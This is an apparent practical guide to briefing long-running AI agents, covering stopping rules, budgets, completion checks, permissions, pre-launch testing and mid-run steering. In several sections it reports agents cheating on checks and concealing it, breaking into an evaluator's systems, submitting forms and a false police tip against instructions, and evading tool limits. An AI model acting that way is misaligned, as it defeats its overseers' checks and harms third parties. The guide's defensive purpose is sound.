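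The agent may still need the user to name one or two cases where it should pause but couldn't recognize the need itself. The director knows that a draft can't be recalled once a board member has read it, so the brief should include "Ask before you send anything to anyone but me." The agent might also find an error in the published second-quarter figures. Correcting them would change the scope of the job and have consequences the agent can't judge.

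A pause can delay an unattended run by hours. The Fable 5 guide suggests giving the agent a tool that shows the user a message without ending the turn. An agent could use it to ask a question and carry on with other work, although Anthropic warns that the model rarely uses the tool unless its instructions mention it.

Some pauses come from the harness rather than the brief. Claude Code can keep an agent working until it meets a stated goal, but Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* warns that this doesn't change the permission settings. In manual mode, the agent still asks before running a command the user hasn't allowed, so an unattended run may stop within its first minute.

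### When the agent is stuck

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an extreme case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It did no damage. Telling the model what to do when stuck might not have prevented this, since the test already had rules, but an agent that hasn't been told has even less reason to stop.

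A blocked condition should state what the agent may try, which workarounds are off limits, and what to report. OpenAI's template asks for the attempted routes, the evidence so far, the obstacle, and the input that would allow progress. For the sales report, the director could write:

> If you can't open the refunds spreadsheet, look for a copy in finance's shared folder. Don't use anyone else's login. If there is no copy, finish the report without refunds, say so on page one, and tell me what access you need.

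In some jobs, an agent that can't finish can still deliver a useful partial result. When a partial result would be worthless or misleading, the brief should tell the agent to stop instead.

### When the budget runs out

A budget can limit time, money or attempts. OpenAI's guide says that when Codex reaches its budget, it should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and the obstacles, and name the next useful step. The guide also says that reaching the limit doesn't mean the task is complete.

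Claude Code's goals blur this distinction a little, because Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal itself. A run that uses all 20 turns then meets the condition as written, so the harness may record the goal as achieved. The user should read the agent's final message before trusting that label.

A limit of twenty turns is also loose, because one turn can last a minute or an hour. If the user closes a session and resumes it later, Claude Code restores an active goal but resets its turn count and timer, so the agent may get more turns or time than the user intended. A spending limit is safer in the harness or the account settings than in the brief, because the agent may be unable to see how much it has spent.

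A limit on attempts is useful when an agent might keep trying variations of the same idea. For example, you could write in the brief, "If three different fixes fail, stop and show me the results." The limit should depend on how long each attempt takes, since 30 attempts at a ten-second test take only five minutes.

### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

Even when the brief sets good stopping conditions, an agent may stop early and promise more work or ask for permission it doesn't need. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends instructing the agent to check its last paragraph before ending a turn. If that paragraph contains a plan, a question or a promise about work not yet done, the agent should do that work immediately.

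A model can also stop early to avoid running out of context. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests a new session or cuts its work short, most often when the harness shows how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises hiding the token count. If that isn't possible, the harness can tell the model that it has ample context left and should continue.

A model may carry on too long by overplanning an ambiguous task or, at high effort settings, by gathering more information than it needs or tidying code that nobody asked it to touch. The guide recommends telling the model to act once it has enough information, to do the simplest thing that works well, and not to reopen decisions the user has already made.

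Instructions against one fault can make the other worse. Under the instruction for unattended work, the model should end its turn only when the task is complete or when it needs input only the user can provide. This doesn't cover running out of budget or meeting an obstacle that the user's input can't remove. Anthropic recommends combining this instruction with the three reasons to pause, but a user who copies either should also add conditions for both cases.

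Whatever the agent's reason for stopping, the user needs an accurate account of what happened. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction to check progress claims against tool results nearly eliminated fabricated reports. The same instruction also requires the model to show the output of failed tests and to state verified results plainly. A report that hedges everything doesn't help the user decide what to check.

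### Who decides that the work is done

A sentence in the brief leaves the decision to the agent that did the work. Harnesses offer stronger methods, which take more effort to set up but need less of the user's attention later:

| Method | Who or what decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the brief | The working agent | It judges its own work |
| Goal in Codex | The working agent, after a reminder to check the evidence | It still judges its own work |
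| Goal in Claude Code | A small separate model, after each turn | It can't open files or run tests |
| Script that blocks the end of a turn | The script | It covers only what someone thought to test |
| Reviewer | A separate model that examines the result | It may be too lenient or too fussy |

The two companies' goals work differently. When Codex gained the feature in April, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it seemed to rely mainly on prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn (Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). OpenAI's guide confirms that the model doing the work can mark a goal complete. The guide requires the model to have evidence, not just a belief that it is probably done, while OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition. A user who relies on that confidence should at least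 specify what evidence it must be based on.

In Anthropic's version, a small model reads the goal and the conversation after each turn and classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, the agent continues with the small model's reason as guidance. The small model can check only what is in the conversation, so it might wrongly classify the goal as met if the agent writes "all tests pass" without running them. The goal should therefore require the test output itself to appear in the conversation.

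A script can test whether the work is finished, however confident the agent's summary is. Claude Code runs such a script, called a Stop hook, whenever the agent is about to end its turn, and the script can send the agent back to work. According to the documentation, Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks. Anthropic's guide to hooks specifies that these are blocks with no tool call in between, and that users can raise the limit. The limit therefore catches an agent that keeps answering without calling a tool. An agent that runs a useless command after each block could presumably continue much longer, so the run still needs a budget.

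Stop hooks also run when the agent stops to ask a question, because Claude Code can't detect whether the agent has finished the job. A script that tests only for success would send an agent with a legitimate question back to work. One solution is to have the agent write its question or obstacle to a file and let the script allow the stop when that file exists. The agent could write the file just to stop early, but the user would see it.

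A reviewer can judge things that a script can't, such as whether the evidence supports an explanation. According to the Fable 5 guide, separate reviewers that start with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticizing its own work. The Claude Code documentation warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to needless complexity. It advises limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or a stated requirement.

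Anthropic gives no figures comparing these methods. For the sales report, a script could check the totals and a reviewer could check the explanations, though a ten-minute run probably needs neither.

### An experiment with a builder and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement built at Anthropic. The one-sentence request was for a program to make retro video games. A planning agent expanded it into 16 features, which a building agent implemented over ten stages.

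Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it. An evaluator agent reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what counted as done. The builder wrote no code until then. The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

The evaluator then clicked through the program as a user would. One criterion was that users could fill a rectangle with tiles by dragging the mouse, but the evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. A stage failed if it scored below a fixed threshold on any of the broader grading criteria, which covered product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.

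Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent for comparison. Both runs used Claude Opus 4.5:

| | Single agent | Planner, builder and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result | Looked plausible, but the game didn't respond to the controls | Playable, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the way |

The single agent's game is a good example of work that looks done. But Rajasekaran compared only one run of each kind and judged both personally. The runs also differed in more than the evaluator, since the planner set a much bigger job and the second run cost 22 times as much. A single agent with a $200 budget and an instruction to play its own game might also have found the fault.

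The evaluator also needed a lot of work. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the result. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and changed its instructions. Even then, it missed some bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

With the newer Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and had the evaluator examine the complete program. Building a music program took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. Of that, the three rounds of evaluation cost only $10.39, but the two rounds of building after the first evaluation cost $42.77. One fault the evaluator found was that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound.

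Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth using when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Models have improved since, so fewer tasks should need one. A user can instead agree on the check with the agent before the work starts, which takes much less effort and doesn't require a second agent. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to draft the goal, then tightening the draft before activating it.

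### Why a passing check doesn't prove success

The music program would have passed a check that the record button changes state when clicked. Every check stands in for something the user cares about, and a result can pass the check without giving the user what they wanted. This can happen by accident, but agents also exploit checks, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*.

Suppose the acceptance check for the invoice search is that every search in `slow_searches.txt` takes less than one second. An agent could store the answers to those searches and return them instantly. The check would pass, but support staff would still wait eight seconds when they searched for any other customer.

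How often this happens depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes cheating rates over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
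| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios presumably give the model an opportunity to cheat, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. This makes the ranking more useful than the rates themselves. A passing check is weak evidence when the model is near the bottom of the table. Even at a rate of 4%, a company that launches hundreds of runs a week could encounter some cheating.

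Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half of the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, so a user can't count on a more capable model to cheat less.

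To make cheating harder, the brief can forbid changes to the tests and explain what the check is for, and the user can keep some test cases hidden from the agent. A developer who tried ten other customer names would discover the stored answers within a minute.

The blocked condition also helps here. If a script keeps the agent running until a test passes, and the agent can't pass the test honestly, it can only keep failing or cheat unless it is allowed to report failure. It's unclear whether allowing this lowers cheating rates much, but it takes only one sentence to add.

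### Which limits also belong in permissions

Agents can treat a limit, like a check, as an obstacle to the goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. Anthropic found that they had minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which the model couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

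Two cases show how written limits fail. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, the same model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while producing examples of tasks on web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms.

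Anthropic thinks clearer targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on safeguards such as training and automatic classifiers.

A user can apply the same reasoning on a smaller scale. A limit belongs in permissions as well as in the brief if a single violation would do harm that the user can't easily undo. That usually includes:

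- sending messages, submitting forms or publishing anything
- deleting or changing live data
- spending money
- using passwords or accounts that the task doesn't need
- changing the tests that decide whether the work is done

The harness can enforce most of these. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex runs in a sandbox that limits the files it can touch, and its network access is off by default. The Claude Code documentation describes written instructions as advisory and recommends hooks for actions that must happen every time. Its guide to hooks recommends permission rules for anything the agent must never do, because a hook's filter may not match every command correctly.

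Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker protection than it seems, because Anthropic observes that after the tenth approval people are just clicking. It is better to allow harmless actions in advance, block dangerous ones, and ask for approval only for the few that need thought.

A written limit is still necessary when permissions enforce it, because an agent can treat a technical barrier alone as a fault to work around. Some of the models in Anthropic's report used link-shortening services to get around a length limit in their own web tool. If the brief explains that the live database is off limits because it holds customers' data, the agent has a reason not to look for another way in. Other limits can only be set in writing. For example, no permission setting keeps customers' names out of a board paper, although a script could search the finished paper for them.

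### The four conditions for the invoice search

The developer could add these conditions to the earlier brief:

> The work is finished when every search in `slow_searches.txt` takes less than one second on the test database and returns the same invoices in the same order as before. I'll also try names that aren't in the file. All existing tests must pass, and you must not change any of them. Show me the output. Pause and ask me before you add a service, spend money or change the format of the results. Otherwise, keep going. If `make_test_db` doesn't work, spend up to 30 minutes trying to repair a copy of it, but don't use the live database instead. If you still can't measure the speed, or three different approaches leave searches above one second, stop and tell me what you tried, the best time you reached and what you would need to go further. Stop after four hours, even if a solution seems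 close. Undo any half-finished change so that the existing tests pass, and tell me what you would try next. Don't describe the work as finished if searches still take more than a second.

The limits of 30 minutes, three approaches and four hours are guesses about what a faster search is worth to this company. A developer who would welcome any improvement could accept two seconds as a partial success. They should say so at launch, because otherwise the agent may undo a useful change when time runs out.

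The developer should back up some of this with permissions. The agent doesn't need a password for the live database, and it should have read-only access to the existing tests. If the test database runs on the same machine, the agent can work without a network connection, which makes it hard to add an outside service without asking. The format of the results is harder to protect with permissions, because the agent has to edit the code that produces them. A test that feeds the new results to the billing team's software would catch a change in the format.

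## Testing the brief before launch

The brief for the invoice search now has a target, limits and stopping conditions, but it contains only what the developer thought of. For example, support staff may often type half a name, and a developer who doesn't take support calls might not know that.

Anthropic's field guide to Claude Fable 5 divides what a user knows and doesn't know into four groups. *Known knowns* are what the user puts in the prompt. *Known unknowns* are questions the user knows they haven't settled, such as a date rule that finance hasn't confirmed. *Unknown knowns* are things the user would never write down because they seem so obvious, but the user would notice if the result got them wrong. *Unknown unknowns* are things the user has never considered.

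A user can settle a known unknown by asking a colleague. Finding the unknown knowns and unknown unknowns usually takes something to react to, and an agent can supply it in several ways:

| Check | User's time | Gaps it tends to find | Gaps it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the task and listing assumptions | 2 minutes | Misreadings of the brief | Guesses the agent doesn't recognize as guesses |
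| Interview | 15 minutes | Facts the user knows but didn't write down | Preferences the user can't put into words |
| Written plan | 15 minutes | Wrong sources, wrong scope, missing steps | Whether the user will like the result |
| Rough prototypes | 30 minutes | Tastes and unstated standards | Problems in the real data |
| Trial on one part | 1 hour | Problems with data, tools and access | Problems that only occur in the other parts |

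The times are rough guesses for a job like the sales report, and few jobs need all five checks.

### Restating the task

The easiest check is to add one sentence to the prompt: "Before you start, look at the files, tell me what you are going to produce, and list your assumptions." If the agent lists the assumption that staff search by full name, the developer can correct it or ask the support team.

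A list of assumptions can reveal gaps that questions would miss. The tool described in *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list the assumptions in its code as it writes. The paper argues that asking a question requires knowing in advance what to ask, whereas the list shows decisions the model has already made. But a short list doesn't prove that the brief is complete, because Wen and colleagues found that agents often fill gaps without noticing them.

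The agent can also rate its chances of success. In Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the coding agent Devin rates its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session and again after making a plan. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks questions to raise it. Cognition found that green sessions were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged pull request (a change the project accepted). It didn't publish the rates themselves, but if red sessions succeeded 30% of the time, for example, green ones would still fail 40% of the time.

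Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to estimate their chances of solving each of 100 coding tasks before starting. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but it solved 22%. Tasks that a model solved had received higher estimates than tasks it failed in 53% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the model, and guessing would give 50%. No information had been deliberately removed from these tasks, so the study is weak evidence about whether agents notice gaps. But a green light is a poor reason to skip the other checks, and the questions that come with a yellow one are probably more useful than the rating.

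### Having the agent interview the user

The field guide suggests asking Claude to interview the user one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the overall design. For unfamiliar work, it suggests a "blind spot pass", in which the user says what they already know and asks the agent what they are likely to have missed. A director who has never reported sales across several currencies might learn that the choice of exchange rate can make growth look like decline.

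In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of interviews before a long run. They adapted 100 software projects for which clients on the freelance site Upwork had paid at least $4,000 each. An agent received an incomplete request, looked through the supplied files and questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start. It then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, with the same interview in its context, answered questions about what the client wanted.

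GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, and 67% of its programs passed every test. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and 63%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% and 60%. So the newest models can learn most of what a client wants in one interview, but 33% to 40% of their programs still failed at least one test.

Results were far worse in an older study, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin et al., 2026), which had seven models interview a simulated user about 101 websites. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 questions in most interviews but uncovered 13%. The models did moderately well on what a site should contain and how it should respond to users, but almost never discovered how the user wanted it to look.

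Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the tests also differ. The agents in SWE-Clar could read the client's files, had instructions to ask about critical details, and got credit for correct inferences. Many of the website requirements were matters of taste, which an interviewer may not think to ask about.

Interviews may also miss limits on what the agent is allowed to do. Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked about permissions, so it's worth adding "and ask me what you must not touch" to the interview request.

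### How well agents recognize that they need to ask

An interview forces the agent to ask something. Without one, the agent has to recognize that it lacks a fact, that it can't find the fact by itself, and that a guess isn't good enough. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries.

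Annotators gave each task three to five "blockers", of which 42% were missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. One ambiguous query asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could not find or guess the answers, and the researchers discarded any task that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. A simulated colleague answered any question aimed at a blocker and replied "irrelevant question" to everything else.

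The main measure, Ask-F1, combines *recall* (the share of blockers the agent asked about) with *precision* (the share of its questions that concerned a blocker):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalizes agents that ask about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

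The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option of asking for it:

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Blockers found | Code, full information | Code, must ask | Blockers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
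| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |

Part of this collapse occurs because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, and the queries have four on average. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once on about 37% of tasks, which is close to its actual 39.3%. A brief with a single gap would do much less harm. Even so, the best model missed about four in ten gaps in queries and nearly two thirds of those in code, where familiar patterns may make a guess seem safe.

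In a small experiment in the paper, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in queries when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. It could still spot many of the contradictions from the description, but it couldn't see most of the gaps without the data. An agent should therefore have read access to the inputs before it lists its assumptions or interviews the user.

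Telling an agent to ask questions can help a lot, depending on the harness. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), found that telling Codex with GPT-5.5 that it *must* ask, and would fail otherwise, raised its success rate from 7% to 53%. For Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the best instructions found raised the success rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code tended to infer answers from the existing code, and did better when told not to. Both products may have improved since May.

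### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that targeted a blocker and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions about code, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

A newer method, CIGAsk, also measures how useful each answer is. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by its information gain:

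gain = log *P*(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

*P* is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" earns little reward because the reply hardly changes *P*, whereas "Which year do you mean?" can earn a lot. A second reward teaches the model when to ask by penalizing it for not asking about ambiguous questions and for asking about clear ones.

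After training, a model with 7 billion parameters asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions about financial tables and 26% of clear ones. Without training, the same model, prompted to choose whether to ask, did so more often for clear questions (41%) than for ambiguous ones (33%). The trained model would still be annoying to work with, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In every 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

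In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train a small separate model, the Clarifier, which monitors a customer service agent's tool calls and asks a question when something seems to be missing. Average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. One of the agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the Clarifier and 18.0% with the user's complete intentions. Better questions could hardly have helped that agent, so the modest average gain doesn't necessarily mean that the questions were poor. Allowing more questions improved success at first, but it then levelled off or fell.

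*CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced a model that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of cases. Most of this evidence comes from small models and simulated users who always know the answer, so for now, a user who wants questions before launch should ask for them.

### Reading and correcting a plan

When a request is fairly vague, one developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks the agent to describe its plan before starting, because it might otherwise do a lot of work and use a lot of tokens on the wrong thing.

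According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), the plan files in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, file locations and tests. A plan like that would show the sales director that the agent intends to use last year's refunds file, but it might not show that the agent has misunderstood why the board wants the report.

People also don't correct plans very often. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 spreadsheet users do one task with an agent that asked questions and proposed a plan, and another with an agent that started at once. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows when users stated new requirements:

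| When the user stated the requirement | With questions and a plan | Starting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 46% | 64% |
| In answer to a question | 37% | 1% |
| After seeing the plan | 7% | (no plan) |
| After seeing the agent's work | 10% | 35% |

The questions uncovered five times as many new requirements as the plan did, and only 10 of the 24 users changed the first plan. Planning took slightly longer (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8) but used about a third fewer tokens. The finished spreadsheets were similar, which isn't surprising when a user can fix anything within minutes. Learning about a requirement before the work starts should matter more in a run of several hours.

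The field guide recommends asking Claude to start its plan with the decisions the user is most likely to change and end with the routine work, so that the plan is easier to correct. The plan for the sales report would start with the sources, the date rule and the treatment of refunds.

The guide also recommends starting a new session once the plan is ready and giving it the plan and any prototypes, so the agent gets the conclusions without the discussion that led to them. A fresh start also helped in Laban and colleagues' experiments.

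### Reacting to prototypes

Some users can't answer a question about what they want until they see an example. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what that tone is. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the user realizes that they want something personal but restrained.

The researchers simulated users like this and told two small models to help the users discover their preferences. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options and uncovered more preferences in creative writing (39.0%, compared with 35.2% without the instruction). Llama 3.1 8B mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and it uncovered fewer preferences in drawing tasks (40.0%, compared with 45.6%). Real people have this problem too, for example when they try to describe a page layout in words, but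 the simulation can't show how common it is because it assumes that users can't answer such questions.

The field guide suggests asking for four "wildly different" designs, or a single page with fake data, before the agent builds a working version. The director could ask for three versions of page one with invented figures. The director might then realize that the board always compares regions with their targets, which nobody had mentioned because everybody in the company knows it.

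A prototype built with invented figures can settle what the report should look like, but it can also hide problems in the real data, such as duplicate invoices or missing currencies, that mean the data can't support the report.

### Trying one part first

A trial uses the real data and tools on a small part of the job. The director could ask for the section on Spain alone. Within an hour, the director might learn that the agent can't open the refunds spreadsheet, that the two sales systems give different figures, and that the "five pages" in the brief leave half a page per region.

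The part used for the trial should be difficult enough to be informative. Spain uses one currency, so the trial doesn't test exchange rates. A region with two currencies and many refunds would be a better choice. Even a good trial won't reveal problems caused by the length of the full run, such as details lost in compaction.

A trial can also show whether the agent can do the job at all. The field guide's author wanted on-screen graphics timed to the words of a launch video but didn't know if Claude could make them, so he had it produce a short prototype first.

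### The case for starting sooner

Preparation can't reveal everything a brief needs. The field guide recommends most of these checks, but it also says that "just planning ahead isn't always enough", because a user may discover deep in the work that they should be solving the problem differently. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a tenth of new requirements emerged only after the agent had changed the spreadsheet, despite the earlier questions and plan.

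Real clients behave similarly. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so nearly a third came later. The timestamps don't show when work began, but some clients had presumably seen a draft before they raised the later requirements.

If a first version of the sales report takes the agent 40 minutes and costs a few dollars, the director may learn more from reading it than from spending another hour on the brief. Such a run is more useful if the agent keeps notes, as the field guide advises. Whenever the agent departs from the plan, it chooses the conservative option, records the decision and carries on. The user can then use the notes to improve the next brief.

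This only works if the user can see what went wrong, because they can't learn from a hidden error, and it gets harder to fix every day. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. Agents that could do most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they hadn't noticed.

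### When to stop preparing

The rule for adding a fact to the brief, *c* < *p* × *k*, also works for a check, if *p* is how much the check lowers the chance of a failed run and *k* is what a failed run costs. That cost has three parts:

*k* = *R* + *H* + *d* × *w*

*R* is the time needed to review the failed work and repeat it. *H* is the harm that repeating the work can't undo, expressed as time. *d* is the number of days before anyone notices the error, and *w* is the extra repair work each of those days adds.

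Suppose one user wants charts for an internal dashboard, made from a copy of the sales data, and another wants to merge duplicate customers in the live database. All the figures below are illustrative and in minutes:

| | Dashboard charts | Merging customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and repeating the work (*R*) | 15 | 120 |
| Harm that can't be undone (*H*) | 0 | 600 |
| Repairs added before anyone notices (*d* × *w*) | 0 | 10 days × 30 = 300 |
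| **Cost of a failed run (*k*)** | **15** | **1,020** |
| Saved by a 15-minute interview that lowers the risk by 20 points | 3 | 204 |
| Saved by a one-hour trial that lowers it by another 15 points | 2 | 153 |
| Saved by one more hour of writing that lowers it by 2 points | 0.3 | 20 |

The first user should launch immediately, perhaps after a two-line restatement, because any error in the charts will be obvious at a glance. The second user should do both the interview and the trial, since a bad merge might send one customer's invoices to another and go unnoticed for two weeks. The second user should skip the extra hour of writing, though, because it would save only 20 minutes on average.

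Nobody knows *p* exactly, but it can't be more than 1, so a check is never worth doing if it takes more time than a failed run would waste. If the last check didn't change anything in the brief, that is also a good sign that it's time to launch.

Making the job safer can take less time than preparing more. If the agent merges customer records in a copy of the database, and somebody inspects a sample before the changes go live, most of the lasting harm and the two weeks of hidden errors disappear. A failed run then sets the team back about 120 minutes. The 15-minute interview would still be worthwhile because it would save 24 minutes, but the one-hour trial would not, because it would save only 18.

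## Correcting an agent while it works

Even a well-tested brief can turn out to be wrong or incomplete after launch. Suppose the sales director forgot to include the date rule and sees after an hour that the agent's draft counts sales by signing date. The agent is still working, so the director can send a correction. How much the correction helps depends on when the agent reads it and how much finished work the agent then revises.

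### When the agent reads a message

A model receives new text only when the harness sends it a request. Nothing the user types can reach the model while it is writing or a tool is running, so the harness has to hold the message and choose when to add it.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, explains this in its documentation for developers who build its Copilot agent into their own programs. A steering message goes through these steps:

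1. The harness holds the message while any tool call that has already started runs to its end.
2. Before the next request to the model in the same turn, the harness adds the message to the conversation as a new user message.
3. The model reads it along with everything else and adjusts its work.
4. If the turn ends before the harness can add the message, it goes to the front of the queue and starts the next turn.

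A tool call under way usually continues, because another program is running it and the model isn't involved until the result comes back. Stopping a command halfway could also leave a file half written, so letting it finish is often safer.

The delay hardly matters if the call is a two-second query, but a single call can carry out many actions. Suppose the agent has started a script that emails the draft to twelve regional managers, one after another. If the director writes "Don't send this to anyone yet" after the second email, the agent won't read the message until the script has sent all twelve.

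Interrupting an agent while its script is sending emails might stop the script after the third email, but it wouldn't recall the first three. *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of Microsoft's code editor VS Code, advises that if an agent is about to do something destructive or expose sensitive information, the user should stop it first and then investigate. The user can then ask which commands have already finished and what effects they had.

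| Method | When the agent reads the message | What may happen first | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the model's next request in the same turn | Tool calls under way finish | The agent is doing something wrong but harmless |
| Queueing | After the turn has ended | The agent finishes everything it was doing | The message adds work and doesn't change the current work |
| Interrupting | As soon as the harness has cancelled the turn | Part of an action may already have taken effect | The next action could do damage |

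*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that interrupting an agent wastes tokens and makes it work things out again. That seems a little strong for Claude Code, which keeps the history when the user presses Escape. The loss should usually be limited to the unfinished step, which is worth losing to stop nine emails from being sent.

### Products use the same words differently

A product's controls may not match these definitions. GitHub's toolkit for developers queues messages by default and steers only on request. The command-line version of Copilot treats everything the user types during a task as steering and has no separate queue.

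Replit's app-building agent steers by default, but users can switch to queueing. It processes queued messages only while a project editor is connected, so a user who queues three follow-ups and closes the laptop may return to find the agent hasn't started any of them.

When a user steers an agent in VS Code, the agent finishes its current tool call, ends its response and starts on the new message. In Augment Code, a coding assistant, "send immediately" interrupts the turn, whereas GitHub's "immediate" mode only steers it. Kiro, a coding agent, reads a steering message at the "next safe point". If the user cancels the turn while the message is waiting, Kiro sends it as a new prompt.

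OpenAI's own documents also differ on what "steering" means. *Codex App Server*, written for developers, defines it narrowly as adding input to the active turn, and describes a separate command for cancelling the turn. *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* uses the word for any instruction sent while Codex is working, including "Once this is done, open a PR" (pull request), which is a request for the next step.

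One user reports in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that steering in the Codex app behaved like queueing. The user sent "go" five times while Codex was responding, and Codex finished its turn before taking the messages one by one. The app may have worked that way at the time. Or Codex may have been writing a final answer with no more tool calls, in which case the harness had no later request in that turn to add a message to.

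Users can take a couple of minutes to test how their harness handles a message sent during a run. They can ask the agent to run three commands that each wait 20 seconds, then send "skip the remaining commands" during the first. If the agent skips the second and third, the message steered it. If it runs all three first, the harness queued the message.

A steering message also can't change what the harness allows. In Codex, it can't switch the model or alter the sandbox. If the developer of the invoice search sees the agent connecting to the live database, writing "use only the test database" doesn't remove the agent's access. It is safer to interrupt the run, remove the access and then continue.

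### An experiment with messages sent mid-run

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, measured what such messages achieve. Their test, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, the shop's management system and a map. The researchers altered each request in three ways and wrote a message to put each one right:

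- **Addition:** the first request lacks a detail, and the message supplies it.
- **Revision:** the first request contains a mistake, such as a wrong date, and the message corrects it.
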